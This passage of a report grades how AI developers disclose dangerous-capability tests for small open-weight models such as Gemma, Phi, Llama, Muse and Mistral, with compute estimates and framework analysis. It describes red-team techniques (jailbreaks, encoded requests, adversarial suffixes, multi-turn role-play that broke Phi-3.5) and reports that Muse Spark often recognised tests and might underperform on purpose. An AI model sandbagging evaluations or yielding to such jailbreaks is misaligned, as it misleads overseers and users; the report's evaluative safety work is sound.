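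Gemma 4 scores 0 on the scale used here. It could arguably score 1 if the comparison with Gemini is read as a claim to have tested for biological or cyber risk, but people deciding whether to download the model would still have no test result to consult. Google DeepMind's Hugging Face page for the pre-trained 31B model shows about 803,000 downloads in a month.

| Model | Year | GPQA Diamond | Published dangerous-capability findings | Grade |
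|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 2024 | 34.3% | Scores for hacking, code vulnerabilities, self-proliferation and persuasion; CBRN knowledge "low" | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 42.4% | CBRN knowledge "low" | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 84.3% | None | 0 |

In 2025, Google ran a CBRN test of Gemma 3 because the model had improved by about 8 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and made other gains in science and mathematics. The next improvement, shown in the last row, was about 42 points, but Google published no such test, which is hard to explain given its reasoning in 2025. Gemma 2's low scores cannot substitute for the missing test because they describe a much weaker model.

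Google may have run the tests and kept the results private, or it may have relied on tests of a stronger Gemini model. The heuristic in the Gemma 3 report would support relying on Gemini tests, but the Gemma 4 report does not repeat it or point to a Gemini assessment. Cost is a less convincing explanation for the whole gap. Studies with human participants are expensive, but Google DeepMind had already built its own set of capture-the-flag exercises and published it on GitHub. Running them again on Gemma 4 would have given a direct comparison with Gemma 2's result of 1 out of 13.

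### Whether Google's safety framework covers Gemma

In the reports for both Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, Google DeepMind says it upholds the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. The Gemma 4 report cites the 2024 announcement of the policy. The current version, 3.1, is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which was published on 17 April 2026 and covers CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and models that speed up AI research or escape human control.

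Google defines critical capability levels for each domain, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. It commits to assessing a new frontier model against these levels before the first external deployment, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Google uses "early warning evaluations" to test specific threat scenarios, and gives the model suitable tools and computing power to try to bring out its full ability.

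The commitment is weaker for models behind the frontier. Google says it "may" check whether such a model has changed enough to need the full assessment. The check considers the model's origin, size, kinds of input and output, and general benchmark scores. It should detect a jump like the one from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, but under this wording Google can choose not to run it.

The rules on assessment do not mention Gemma, so they apply to it only if Google counts it as a frontier model. The Gemma 4 card advertises "frontier-level performance at each size", but this claim is relative to model size. Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 4 31B ranked 43rd in June 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's blind comparisons of answers. If Google does not count Gemma as a frontier model, it can truthfully say that it followed the framework without having run any dangerous-capability tests on Gemma.

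The framework treats open weights mainly as a security question. Google recognises that releasing a model's weights may allow people to remove its safeguards, and recommends strong protection against theft for models that reach a critical level. It allows an exception where it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. It can also consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have weaker protections, which resembles its argument for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

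A model at a critical level for misuse would also need deployment safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Google's examples include monitoring, account moderation, user verification and additional safety training. Only the safety training would stay with an open model like Gemma when people run it on their own computers, and they could undo it. This makes it more important to know before release whether a Gemma model has reached a critical level.

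### Specialised variants

The grades above apply only to the general-purpose Gemma models. Google also adapts Gemma for particular uses, and its documentation site has separate cards for several of these variants, including FunctionGemma, EmbeddingGemma and ShieldGemma. A variant's own documents may not include all its results. CodeGemma's hacking scores, for example, appear in the Gemma 2 report.

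The medical and drug-discovery variants are more relevant to biological and chemical risk. The medical models have their own reports, *MedGemma Technical Report* (Yang, Sellergren and colleagues, 2025) and *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Mahvar and colleagues, 2026). Further training on medical or pharmaceutical data could increase the kind of knowledge that Google's CBRN questions measure. The finding that Gemma 3's knowledge was low therefore does not necessarily apply to a specialised model, even one with the same number of parameters and almost the same training compute.

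## Microsoft's Phi

Microsoft released three sets of small open-weight Phi models in 2024 (Phi-3, Phi-3.5 and Phi-4) and published safety results with each. Almost all of these results describe how the models respond to requests for unacceptable content. None measures how much a model could help with a weapon or a cyber attack, or what it could do on its own.

The emphasis reflects the users Microsoft had in mind. For Phi-3, it chose harm categories to match its Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for building AI products, and based its scenarios on the most common ways people might get harmful content from a chatbot. These tests help a business building Phi into a product learn what its customers will see. They are much less informative about someone who downloads the weights to misuse them.

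### The break-fix cycle for Phi-3

The Phi-3 models, released in April 2024, have between 3.8 and 14 billion parameters. Haider, Perez-Becker, Portet and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe the "break-fix" cycle that Microsoft used to make them safer. It has five steps:

1. **Curate data.** The team took public safety datasets and improved them, for instance by having GPT-4 rewrite the answers. It also wrote new datasets aimed at failures that testers had found.
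2. **Train.** It mixed the safety data with ordinary training examples. The model first learned to imitate good answers and then learned from pairs of better and worse ones.
3. **Benchmark.** The team scored many candidate versions for safety and general quality, and picked the best.
4. **Red-team.** Microsoft's AI Red Team, a central group that works independently of the training team, attacked those candidates.
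5. **Find failures.** The benchmark and red-team results showed where the model was still weak, which determined the data for the next round.

Microsoft repeated the cycle several times. On the red team's own prompts, the amount of harmful content fell by 75% on average.

The red team played two kinds of user. One asked directly for harmful content, and the other tried to get around the model's refusals with encoded text, published jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat safety training) or conversations that began innocently and escalated. The categories included current events, phishing and cybersecurity, fairness and bias, hate speech, sexual content, and violence. The list does not mention CBRN weapons or autonomous action. For cybersecurity, the red team looked for harmful content and did not test whether an attack would work.

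The benchmarks had the same limitation, although some of them did measure an ability.

| Test | What Microsoft measured |
|---|---|
| Simulated conversations | How often the model produced harmful or copyrighted text, and whether its answers stuck to the material supplied |
| XSTest | How often it refused 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones |
| DecodingTrust | How well it recognised problems such as stereotypes and immoral acts, and whether it protected private data |
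| ToxiGen | How well it detected hate speech |

DecodingTrust and ToxiGen mostly test skills that a content moderator needs. Haider and colleagues caution that the DecodingTrust scores indicate how well a model detects harmful content, not what it generates. On XSTest, which measures refusal directly, the earlier Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) refused 1.5% of the unsafe prompts, while Phi-3-medium (14 billion) refused 79%. Phi-3-medium would look far less dangerous by refusal rate alone, even though it is five times as large.

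Microsoft could also have tested capabilities. It ran the red team's prompts on the models before and after safety training to measure the effect of the break-fix cycle, so it already had versions with few safeguards. Running a set of hacking exercises on those versions would have produced a capability result and partly met grade 3's requirement for a test with weakened safeguards.

Instead, Microsoft argued that releasing Phi-3 would not meaningfully add to overall risk, because larger and more advanced models were already available. Google made the same argument for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and neither company supported it with measurements of what the larger models could do. Microsoft also warns in the Phi-3 paper that people might use the model for fraud, spam or writing malware, but does not estimate how good it would be at any of them.

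Phi-3 receives a 0 under the same rule as Gemma 4. The case for a 1 is stronger here because Microsoft names cybersecurity as a category, but it still published no capability finding.

Phi-3.5 followed in August 2024, with better support for languages other than English. Fluent speakers tested its mixture-of-experts version in Chinese, Dutch, English and Spanish, focusing on violence, sexual content and hate speech. The model usually withstood common jailbreaks, but role-play over several turns got it to produce prohibited content in all four languages. Phi-3.5 scores 0 because these tests measured refusals rather than dangerous capabilities.

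### Phi-4

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Model Card* (December 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model and three kinds of safety evaluation: open-source safety benchmarks, simulated adversarial conversations, and work with the AI Red Team. The red team again tested scenarios involving both average and hostile users. Its attacks included jailbreaks, encoded requests, multi-turn conversations and adversarial suffixes, which are algorithm-generated strings added to a prompt to break the model's refusals.

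Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* explains how the company uses simulated conversations to measure the proportion of a model's replies that contain harmful content. One AI model plays a hostile user and talks to the model being tested. Another labels the replies according to written policies, and people check a sample of its labels against their own.

The published results of these simulations for Phi-4 cover copyrighted material, hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence, jailbreaks and whether answers stick to the supplied text. None of these results measure capability in biology, cyber or autonomy, so Phi-4 also receives a 0.

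Phi-4's results on general benchmarks gave Microsoft a reason to look further. On GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, Phi-4 scored 56.1%, compared with 31.2% for the Phi-3 model of the same size. That gain of about 25 points was roughly three times the gain that helped prompt Google to retest Gemma 3. Phi-4 also beat every other model in the card's comparison, including OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, which scored 50.6%. This weakens the argument from larger models, at least for scientific reasoning.

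Phi-4 did poorly, however, on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. It answered 3.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 7.6% for Phi-3 and 39.4% for GPT-4o. General benchmarks cannot show whether a model that reasons well but recalls few facts would be of little use to someone planning a biological attack, or would become useful once that person supplied the relevant papers.

Lack of testing capacity is not an obvious explanation. Microsoft says its AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024, covering every Phi release, and added two outside tools, Inspect and Vivaria, for cybersecurity exercises. Microsoft does not say whether those exercises included Phi.

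### Phi-4's training compute, estimated two ways

Microsoft discloses enough about Phi-4 to estimate its training compute from two independent sets of figures. The first uses the standard formula, with 14 billion parameters and 9.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × (14 × 10^9) × (9.8 × 10^12) ≈ 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The second uses the hardware. Microsoft trained the model for 21 days on 1,920 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the most these chips could have done is:

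1,920 × (21 × 86,400) × 10^15 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so no real training run reaches that ceiling. The table uses 40% of peak speed as a plausible average.

| Method | Estimated compute | Share of the EU's 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 8% |
| Hardware at 40% of peak speed | 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 14% |
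| Hardware at full speed throughout | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 35% |

The two methods would agree if the chips had averaged about 24% of their peak speed. Interruptions, or training stages that the token count leaves out, could explain the difference. It has no legal consequence, because even at full speed the same chips would have needed about 60 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is roughly twice as fast, they would have produced only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in 21 days.

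Microsoft used other models to write "textbook-like" synthetic data to teach Phi-4 mathematics, programming and reasoning. Neither estimate includes the computation used to write this data, although some of Phi-4's ability comes from it.

### Reasoning models and computer-use agents

Microsoft has since released at least seven more Phi models. The first were Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and Phi-4-multimodal, which also processes images and speech (MSPoweruser, *Phi-4-mini, Microsoft's new next-gen small model, has finally arrived*). In April 2025, Microsoft's *One year of Phi* introduced Phi-4-reasoning, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Phi-4-mini-reasoning. Microsoft has also released Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning, a faster version (Windows Central, *Microsoft's new 'flash' reasoning AI model ships with a hybrid architecture*), and Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, which works with text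 and images.

Announcements and news coverage of these later models deal mainly with speed and benchmark scores, which can't be used to grade them. The models are left ungraded here, which is different from a grade of 0. Phi-4's grade does not carry over to them, because further training can change a model's capabilities.

Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models outperform larger models and run on your laptop*. This is a form of distillation. Safety results for the original Phi-4 cannot show how much better the new model became at tasks such as planning an attack or working through a laboratory problem.

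Other releases raise an obvious question about autonomy. VentureBeat's *Microsoft built Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B to know when to think* quotes Microsoft's claim that the model "excels at computer use", meaning that it can operate software through the screen as a person does. The article also reports that the model was trained on about 200 billion tokens of multimodal data. By the standard formula, training on that data took about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.2% of the EU threshold.

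Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes another model, Fara-7B, as open-weight, "ultra-compact" and designed specifically for computer use. A model with 7 billion parameters would need about 238 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. A capability test for a computer-use agent could resemble the self-proliferation tasks that Google used to test Gemma 2.

Microsoft does treat this kind of software as sensitive. Its Sensitive Uses programme, an internal review for high-impact applications, handled more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30% of them concerned computer-use agents, other agentic AI or autonomy in office work. These counts don't measure what any small agent was able to do.

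Microsoft also makes small models outside the Phi family. Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, announced MAI-Code-1-Flash, a coding model with 5 billion active parameters. It would have to be trained on about 333 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold. Suleyman says Microsoft published detailed safety and technical reports alongside its new models, and that developers will be able to tune the weights. Relying on refusal rates is therefore a problem here too, even if Microsoft never offers the weights for download.

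### Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out a procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities, but its criteria for which models to assess make it unlikely to cover Phi. Microsoft published the framework in February 2025, two months after Phi-4, and revised it a year later.

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy | The same three, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
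| Models that enter | Those that Microsoft is optimising for frontier capabilities or expects to have them, and any with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training | Those subject to frontier requirements in laws such as the EU AI Act and the California and New York acts, and those that Microsoft fine-tunes with more than a third of the base model's compute |

In the first stage, Microsoft checks "leading indicators" by running general benchmarks in six areas, including scientific reasoning, software engineering, and autonomy and tool use, on the theory that a model needs these skills before it can be dangerous. Microsoft repeats the check at several points in training and again before deployment.

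A model that shows frontier capabilities goes on to the second stage, a deeper assessment of the tracked capabilities themselves. Evaluators try to find the most the model can do by fine-tuning it for the task or connecting it to tools, and consider how much it adds to what is already available, including other open-weight models. They then rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical. For autonomy, a low rating means the model can complete a few basic tasks, such as programming jobs that take a person less than an hour. A high rating means it can do several days of general work and recover from complex errors, or handle most coding tasks at expert level. Microsoft must reduce a high or critical risk to medium or below before release.

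Phi models would have had difficulty qualifying under either set of rules. Under the 2025 version, a model had frontier capabilities if it significantly surpassed the best existing models in one area or outperformed them in most. A small model could therefore match the previous year's best models and still not qualify, because the best models had since improved. Phi-4 was also trained with only about 1% of the 10^26 FLOP that would have triggered the check automatically.

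The 2026 revision effectively lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP for models on the European market, but it removes the separate criterion for models that Microsoft expects to be unusually capable. A Phi model would now be covered only if it became subject to a frontier law, for instance because the European Commission designated it, or if it received very heavy fine-tuning. For Phi-4, that fine-tuning would take about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the model's estimated compute, which is equivalent to further training on more than 3 trillion tokens. The 200 billion tokens reported for Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B are far below that amount.

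Microsoft deliberately exempts less capable models from the framework's requirements. It says that it optimises many of these models for speed and efficiency, and that its general AI governance programme covers them. The exemption is reasonable for the second stage, which needs specialists and a lot of staff time, but harder to justify for the first, which consists of benchmarks similar to those Microsoft already runs on Phi.

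No Phi model is publicly known to have entered even the first stage. Microsoft might have screened one without announcing it, since by 2026 it had added benchmarks of biology research and agentic skills to its internal testing platform and was working with outside experts in biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A deeper assessment would be harder to miss, because in both versions of the framework Microsoft commits to publishing a model's risk classification and relevant evaluations, with sensitive details removed. The documents it released with Phi-3, Phi-3.5 and Phi-4 contain no such classification.

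## Meta's Llama and Muse models

Meta's Llama 3.1 family includes one model above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and two below it. A single report covers all three, but Meta ran its main dangerous-capability tests only on the larger two. The tests included two uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. Two years later, Meta published chemistry and biology scores for a small open-weight model called Muse Glimmer, but inferred its cyber and autonomy ratings from tests of a larger model.

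### Llama 3.1 on both sides of the threshold

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes all three and reports that Meta trained the largest on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The standard formula gives the same compute figure, which is a useful check on the formula. For the smaller sizes, the estimates below use 15 trillion tokens, Meta's approximate figure for its training data.

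| Llama 3.1 size | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of the EU's 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 7% |
| 70B | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 63% |
| 405B | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 380% |

Only the 405B model exceeds the EU threshold, and none of the three reaches the US threshold. The 70B model would have needed about 9 trillion more tokens to pass the EU threshold of 10^25. It benefited from the larger model's compute, because Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones in the later stages of training.

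### The uplift studies of 2024

For the cyber study, Meta recruited 62 internal volunteers, 31 with offensive security experience and 31 novices. Each attempted two simulated hacking challenges of similar difficulty, the first with internet access but no language model and the second with both the internet and Llama 3.1 405B. Meta compared how many attack phases they completed and found "insignificant uplift" for both groups.

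Every volunteer used the model second, so the study cannot separate the model's effect from that of practice, tiredness or a slightly harder second challenge. Meta could have avoided this by having half the volunteers use the model first. Its report also omits the completion rates, so readers cannot tell whether the model made no difference or one too small to detect with 62 people.

The chemical and biological study had a better design because it included a control group. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, from acquiring an agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training in relevant fields, and others had a moderate amount. The control teams used only the internet, while the remaining teams also had a Llama model that could search the web, run code and consult hundreds of scientific papers Meta had loaded in advance.

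Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored the plans for accuracy, detail, ability to avoid detection and chance of success. Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or for the 70B and 405B models separately. It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of adding to chemical or biological attacks.

Meta doesn't report the number of teams or their scores. It says a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs, showed the sample was large enough, but it doesn't say how small an effect the study could have detected. The outcome measured was a written plan, which is only part of what an attacker would need to get right. Meta also doesn't report a version of either study with refusals removed. If the model declined some of the teams' questions, the results reflect its refusals as well as its knowledge.

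Even so, the 70B result is unusual because Meta tested an open-weight model below the threshold with people attempting a weapons-related task. For Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Google published only a qualitative judgement of weapons knowledge.

### Automated cyber tests

Meta also ran a set of cyber tests without human participants. The table shows those most relevant to attacks.

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
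|---|---|---|
| Simulated spear phishing (deceiving a chosen victim) | 24% of attempts succeeded | 14% of attempts succeeded |
| Ransomware attack on a practice machine | No access gained in 20 runs | No access gained in 23 runs |
| Requests to run malicious code | Complied with 3.8% | Complied with 10.4% |

In the ransomware test, the models issued their own commands on one virtual machine to attack another with known weaknesses. They were good at finding open ports and network services but failed every time they tried to exploit a weakness. In a separate set of capture-the-flag exercises, Meta found that Llama did no better than common tools that do not use language models, but Meta gives no score. The last row of the table measures refusals more than ability.

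Llama 3.1 70B did better than the 405B model at phishing, which complicates the practice of testing the largest model and applying the findings to smaller ones. However, Meta used the 70B model as both the victim and the judge, so it may have had an advantage in persuading a copy of itself.

Llama 3.1 gets a grade of 2. It has results in all three domains, with several baselines, but no test with weakened safeguards. The 8B model gets the same grade because it belongs to the same family, although Meta included it in neither uplift study and reports results for it mainly on writing insecure code. Inferring the 8B model's risk from the 405B results is better supported than Google's similar inference for Gemma 3, because Meta names the stronger model, both models come from the same generation, and the 8B model is clearly weaker, scoring 32.8% on the GPQA science questions against 51.1% for the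 405B model.

Meta released the original Llama 3 models, in 8B and 70B sizes, in April 2024, three months before the Llama 3 paper. All of the paper's results are for Llama 3.1, so they cannot be used to grade the April release.

### Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3

Meta extended the Llama family to version 3.3, with sizes from 1 to 405 billion parameters, according to the language-model review *LLMs4All* (2025). Llama 3.2 added models of 1B, 3B, 11B and 90B, and Llama 3.3 is a 70B model. To reach the EU threshold, the 90B model would have needed about 18.5 trillion training tokens and Llama 3.3 about 24 trillion.

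Meta's 2024 test results for Llama 3.1 probably overstate what the 1B and 3B models can do, because those models are much smaller. Llama 3.3 has the same number of parameters as one of the tested models, but it may be more capable because further training can improve a model without changing its size.

The 11B and 90B models accept images. In experiments it described in 2024, Meta added this ability to a language model by attaching new layers and leaving the original parameters unchanged, which kept the model's performance on text the same. If Meta built the Llama 3.2 models this way, the text-based findings should still apply. But the uplift studies could not show whether a model that accepts images would help someone who photographs a failed experiment and asks what went wrong.

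This report leaves Llama 3.2 and 3.3 ungraded, as it does the later Phi models, because a grade must be based on what Meta published about those releases, not on what it found for Llama 3.1.

### Llama 4 and its larger teacher

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Both are mixture-of-experts models with 17 billion active parameters, and Scout has 109 billion in total and Maverick 400 billion, according to the catalogue page Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, from a university centre that scores developers on disclosure, gives about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. So:

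Scout: 6 × (17 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Maverick: 6 × (17 × 10^9) × (22 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Scout's training compute is 41% of the EU threshold and Maverick's is 22%, although Maverick has nearly four times as many total parameters. If all of Maverick's parameters were active, training it on the same data would have used about 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

*The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey, reports that Meta also previewed a substantially larger teacher model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Scout and Maverick were released. A model would exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP with more than about 42 billion active parameters if trained on 40 trillion tokens, or about 76 billion if trained on 22 trillion. Behemoth would therefore need only two and a half to four and a half times as many active parameters as Scout or Maverick to exceed the threshold,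 which is likely given how much larger it is. Scout and Maverick, as its students, benefit from the computation used to train Behemoth while remaining below the threshold themselves.

In the Llama 4 model card, Meta describes its work on weapons and hacking as part of its red-teaming. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, reproduces a passage in which Meta names chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials, child safety, and cyber attacks as areas of additional focus. The passage describes Meta's efforts but gives no test results, so on its own it scores a 1.

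The Llama 4 passage repeats two phrases from the 2024 report, in which Meta wrote that it conducted "recurring red teaming exercises" and used the findings to improve its "benchmarks and safety tuning datasets". Reusing a description of a standing procedure is normal, but the repeated wording gives readers little information about the new model.

### Muse Glimmer and what it learned from Muse Spark

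In April 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark, its first model without open weights, as The Decoder reported in *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller, open-weight model for running AI agents on a personal computer. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's model card for a compressed version, Muse Glimmer has 29.6 billion parameters, all active, and was distilled from Muse Spark.

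Meta trained Glimmer mainly by logit distillation, according to Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model*. In this method, a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token at each point in a text. This gives the student much more information than the text alone, which shows only the token that came next. Meta then trained Glimmer on longer, agent-heavy material, and finally combined worked examples, reinforcement learning and a second kind of distillation in which the student learns from the teacher's feedback on the student's own answers.

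The card gives no token count. Glimmer would have needed about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, so it is probably below the threshold. Its teacher could be above or below it. The open version of Muse Spark that Meta released in October has 42 billion active parameters, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. A model of that size would reach the threshold at about 40 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for Llama 4 Scout, before any reinforcement learning.

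Distillation also adds little to the student's compute. The teacher only has to make predictions, which takes two operations per active parameter for each token, while the student needs the full six. Assuming 15 trillion tokens and a teacher with 42 billion active parameters:

Training the student: 6 × (29.6 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Running the teacher: 2 × (42 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

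The total is just under 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 40% of the EU threshold. It excludes the teacher's training run.

Meta published results on the same six chemistry and biology tests for both models. Three (MBCT, HPCT and VCT) test practical knowledge and troubleshooting in molecular biology, human pathogens and virology. The WMDP tests cover knowledge that could be used for either research or weapons, and ProtocolQA involves finding errors in laboratory instructions. The Glimmer card also includes scores for Google's Gemma 4 31B and for Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

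| Test | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark | Gemma 4 31B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 41.5% | 54.4% | 50.6% | 58.9% |
| HPCT | 52.3% | 55.7% | 54.0% | 59.6% |
| VCT | 37.0% | 49.7% | 43.5% | 48.0% |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5% | 88.4% | 85.9% | 89.1% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2% | 85.6% | 80.5% | 84.2% |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2% | 87.3% | 75.8% | 81.9% |

Glimmer's scores range from 74% to 98% of its teacher's. Distillation may not fully explain these scores, since Gemma 4 beats Glimmer on four of the six tests and does not have Muse Spark as a declared teacher. The table also includes biological and chemical results for Gemma 4 that Google left out of its own documents.

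Meta argues that Glimmer is unlikely to enable new threats because it is about as capable as other models of its size and weaker than larger open-weight ones. Google and Microsoft made similar arguments for Gemma and Phi without measuring the other models, whereas Meta gives figures for the comparison. The comparison is still only relative, so a developer can show that a new release adds little to what is available even when the available models are already dangerous. Kimi K3, for example, scores about as well as Muse Spark, which Meta rated as likely "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards.

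### Ratings that Meta inferred

Meta gives Glimmer its lowest rating, "moderate or lower", in all three domains it tracks: chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and loss of control, which covers risks from autonomous behaviour. It marks the ratings for cyber attacks and loss of control as "inferred". Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which received the same rating in both domains.

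Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, gives detailed results for the model. It reports that Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the hacking exercises in CyBench on a single attempt, compared with 93.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and completed none of the ten harder scenarios in another test. These scores support a modest cyber rating for Muse Spark, and a weaker model would normally warrant one too.

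The inference has weaknesses. Meta designed Glimmer for coding and long chains of actions, and The Decoder reports that the company admitted to gaps in Muse Spark's performance on such work. A student model could be weaker than its teacher overall and still come close to it or surpass it in a skill that matters for hacking. Running CyBench on Glimmer would have settled the question.

The two models also reach users differently. Meta rated Muse Spark as part of its Meta AI service, and cited refusals and misuse monitoring as well as the model's limited ability. It excluded malicious fine-tuning (further training to make a model more harmful) because it assumed that users could not access the weights. Meta applied the same rating to Glimmer, but the assumption fails there because anyone can download Glimmer's weights.

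Meta also published less about Glimmer's chemical and biological testing than about Muse Spark's. It tested both models on the practical obstacles that would otherwise stop an attacker, such as acquiring and producing an agent. It published Muse Spark's scores (66.7 for chemical threats, 50.0 for biological threats and 92.0 for carrying out an operation) but only the resulting rating for Glimmer.

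Glimmer earns a 2 for its chemistry and biology scores. Its card does not mention a test with weakened safeguards, although Meta had kept a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, without safety training, to estimate the most that model could do. Muse Spark earns a 3 because the requirement for weakened safeguards applies only to open weights. Meta therefore published a fuller assessment of Muse Spark, which it could monitor and withdraw, than of the open-weight Glimmer, which it could not.

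Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. This makes Muse Spark's scores somewhat harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform. In its own dangerous-capability tests, Meta found almost no such recognition and little evidence of deliberate underperformance.

### Meta's framework and the release of Muse Spark's weights

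Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* commits the company to publishing a full report, of the kind it wrote for Muse Spark, for every release of "Frontier AI", open or closed. This includes any frontier model that Meta trains from scratch. An update to an existing model qualifies if it involves a substantial increase in compute, crosses a risk threshold, or materially increases capabilities in one of the tracked domains. The report has to cover the method, the elicitation and the results for comparable models, with a human expert baseline where one exists.

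Meta also published a separate assessment of Contemplating mode, a new mode of its closed model, Muse Spark. The mode runs several agents in parallel on one problem. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) covers its chemical, biological and cyber capabilities.

Glimmer did not require such a report. Meta says the model is not Frontier AI under the framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, and that it assessed Glimmer "as a matter of prudence". If being weaker than the company's flagship is enough for an exemption, almost any small model that Meta distils from a flagship will be exempt, however capable such models become. Glimmer scores 83.5% on GPQA Diamond with extended reasoning. Llama 3.1 405B, which exceeded the EU threshold, scored 51.1% on GPQA in 2024 without it.

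EU law exempts truly open-source models without systemic risk from some documentation duties, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Glimmer has a permissive licence, so EU regulators might not receive the technical documentation that other developers must keep for them.

The framework has a clearer rule for a closed model that becomes open, which Meta gives as an example of when it would update a preparedness report. The rule became relevant on 15 October 2026, when Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters in total. By then Meta had a more advanced closed model, Muse Wonder. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie.

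For the original Muse Spark, Meta relied on refusals, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring to bring the chemical and biological risk down from "high". Of these safeguards, only the refusals can be included in the released weights. Meta gave the open version extra safety training to make it harder to misuse when there are no external guardrails, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model*. Muse Spark Open is ungraded here because the April report cannot substitute for an assessment of the open version. For the model to receive a 3, Meta would have to publish an assessment of what it can do after someone has trained its refusals away.

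## Mistral

Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023, is subject to EU law and releases many small open-weight models and a few large ones. Its most substantial published results on dangerous capabilities are cyber scores for Mistral Large 4, which came out in October 2026 and was probably trained with more compute than the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Mistral presented those scores mainly as evidence that the model is good at defending software.

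### The releases and their likely compute

Mistral AI's *Changelog* (2026) lists nearly 30 language models between January 2025 and October 2026, not counting tools for speech, document scanning and search. Mistral did not publish the weights of some, such as Medium 3 and Magistral Medium. The table covers the main open-weight models. Because Mistral seldom gives token counts, the table shows how many training tokens each model would need to reach the EU threshold under the standard formula.

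| Model | Released | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 3, 3.1 and 3.2 | January to June 2025 | 24B | 69 trillion |
| Magistral Small (reasoning) | June to September 2025 | 24B | 69 trillion |
| Devstral Small and Small 2 (coding) | May to December 2025 | 24B | 69 trillion |
| Ministral 3 | December 2025 | 3B, 8B and 14B | 119 trillion for the 14B |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | 41B of 675B | 41 trillion |
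| Devstral 2 (coding) | December 2025 | 123B | 14 trillion |
| Small 4 | March 2026 | 6.5B of 119B | 256 trillion |
| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 128B | 13 trillion |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | 49B to 52B of about 1.05 trillion | 32 to 34 trillion |

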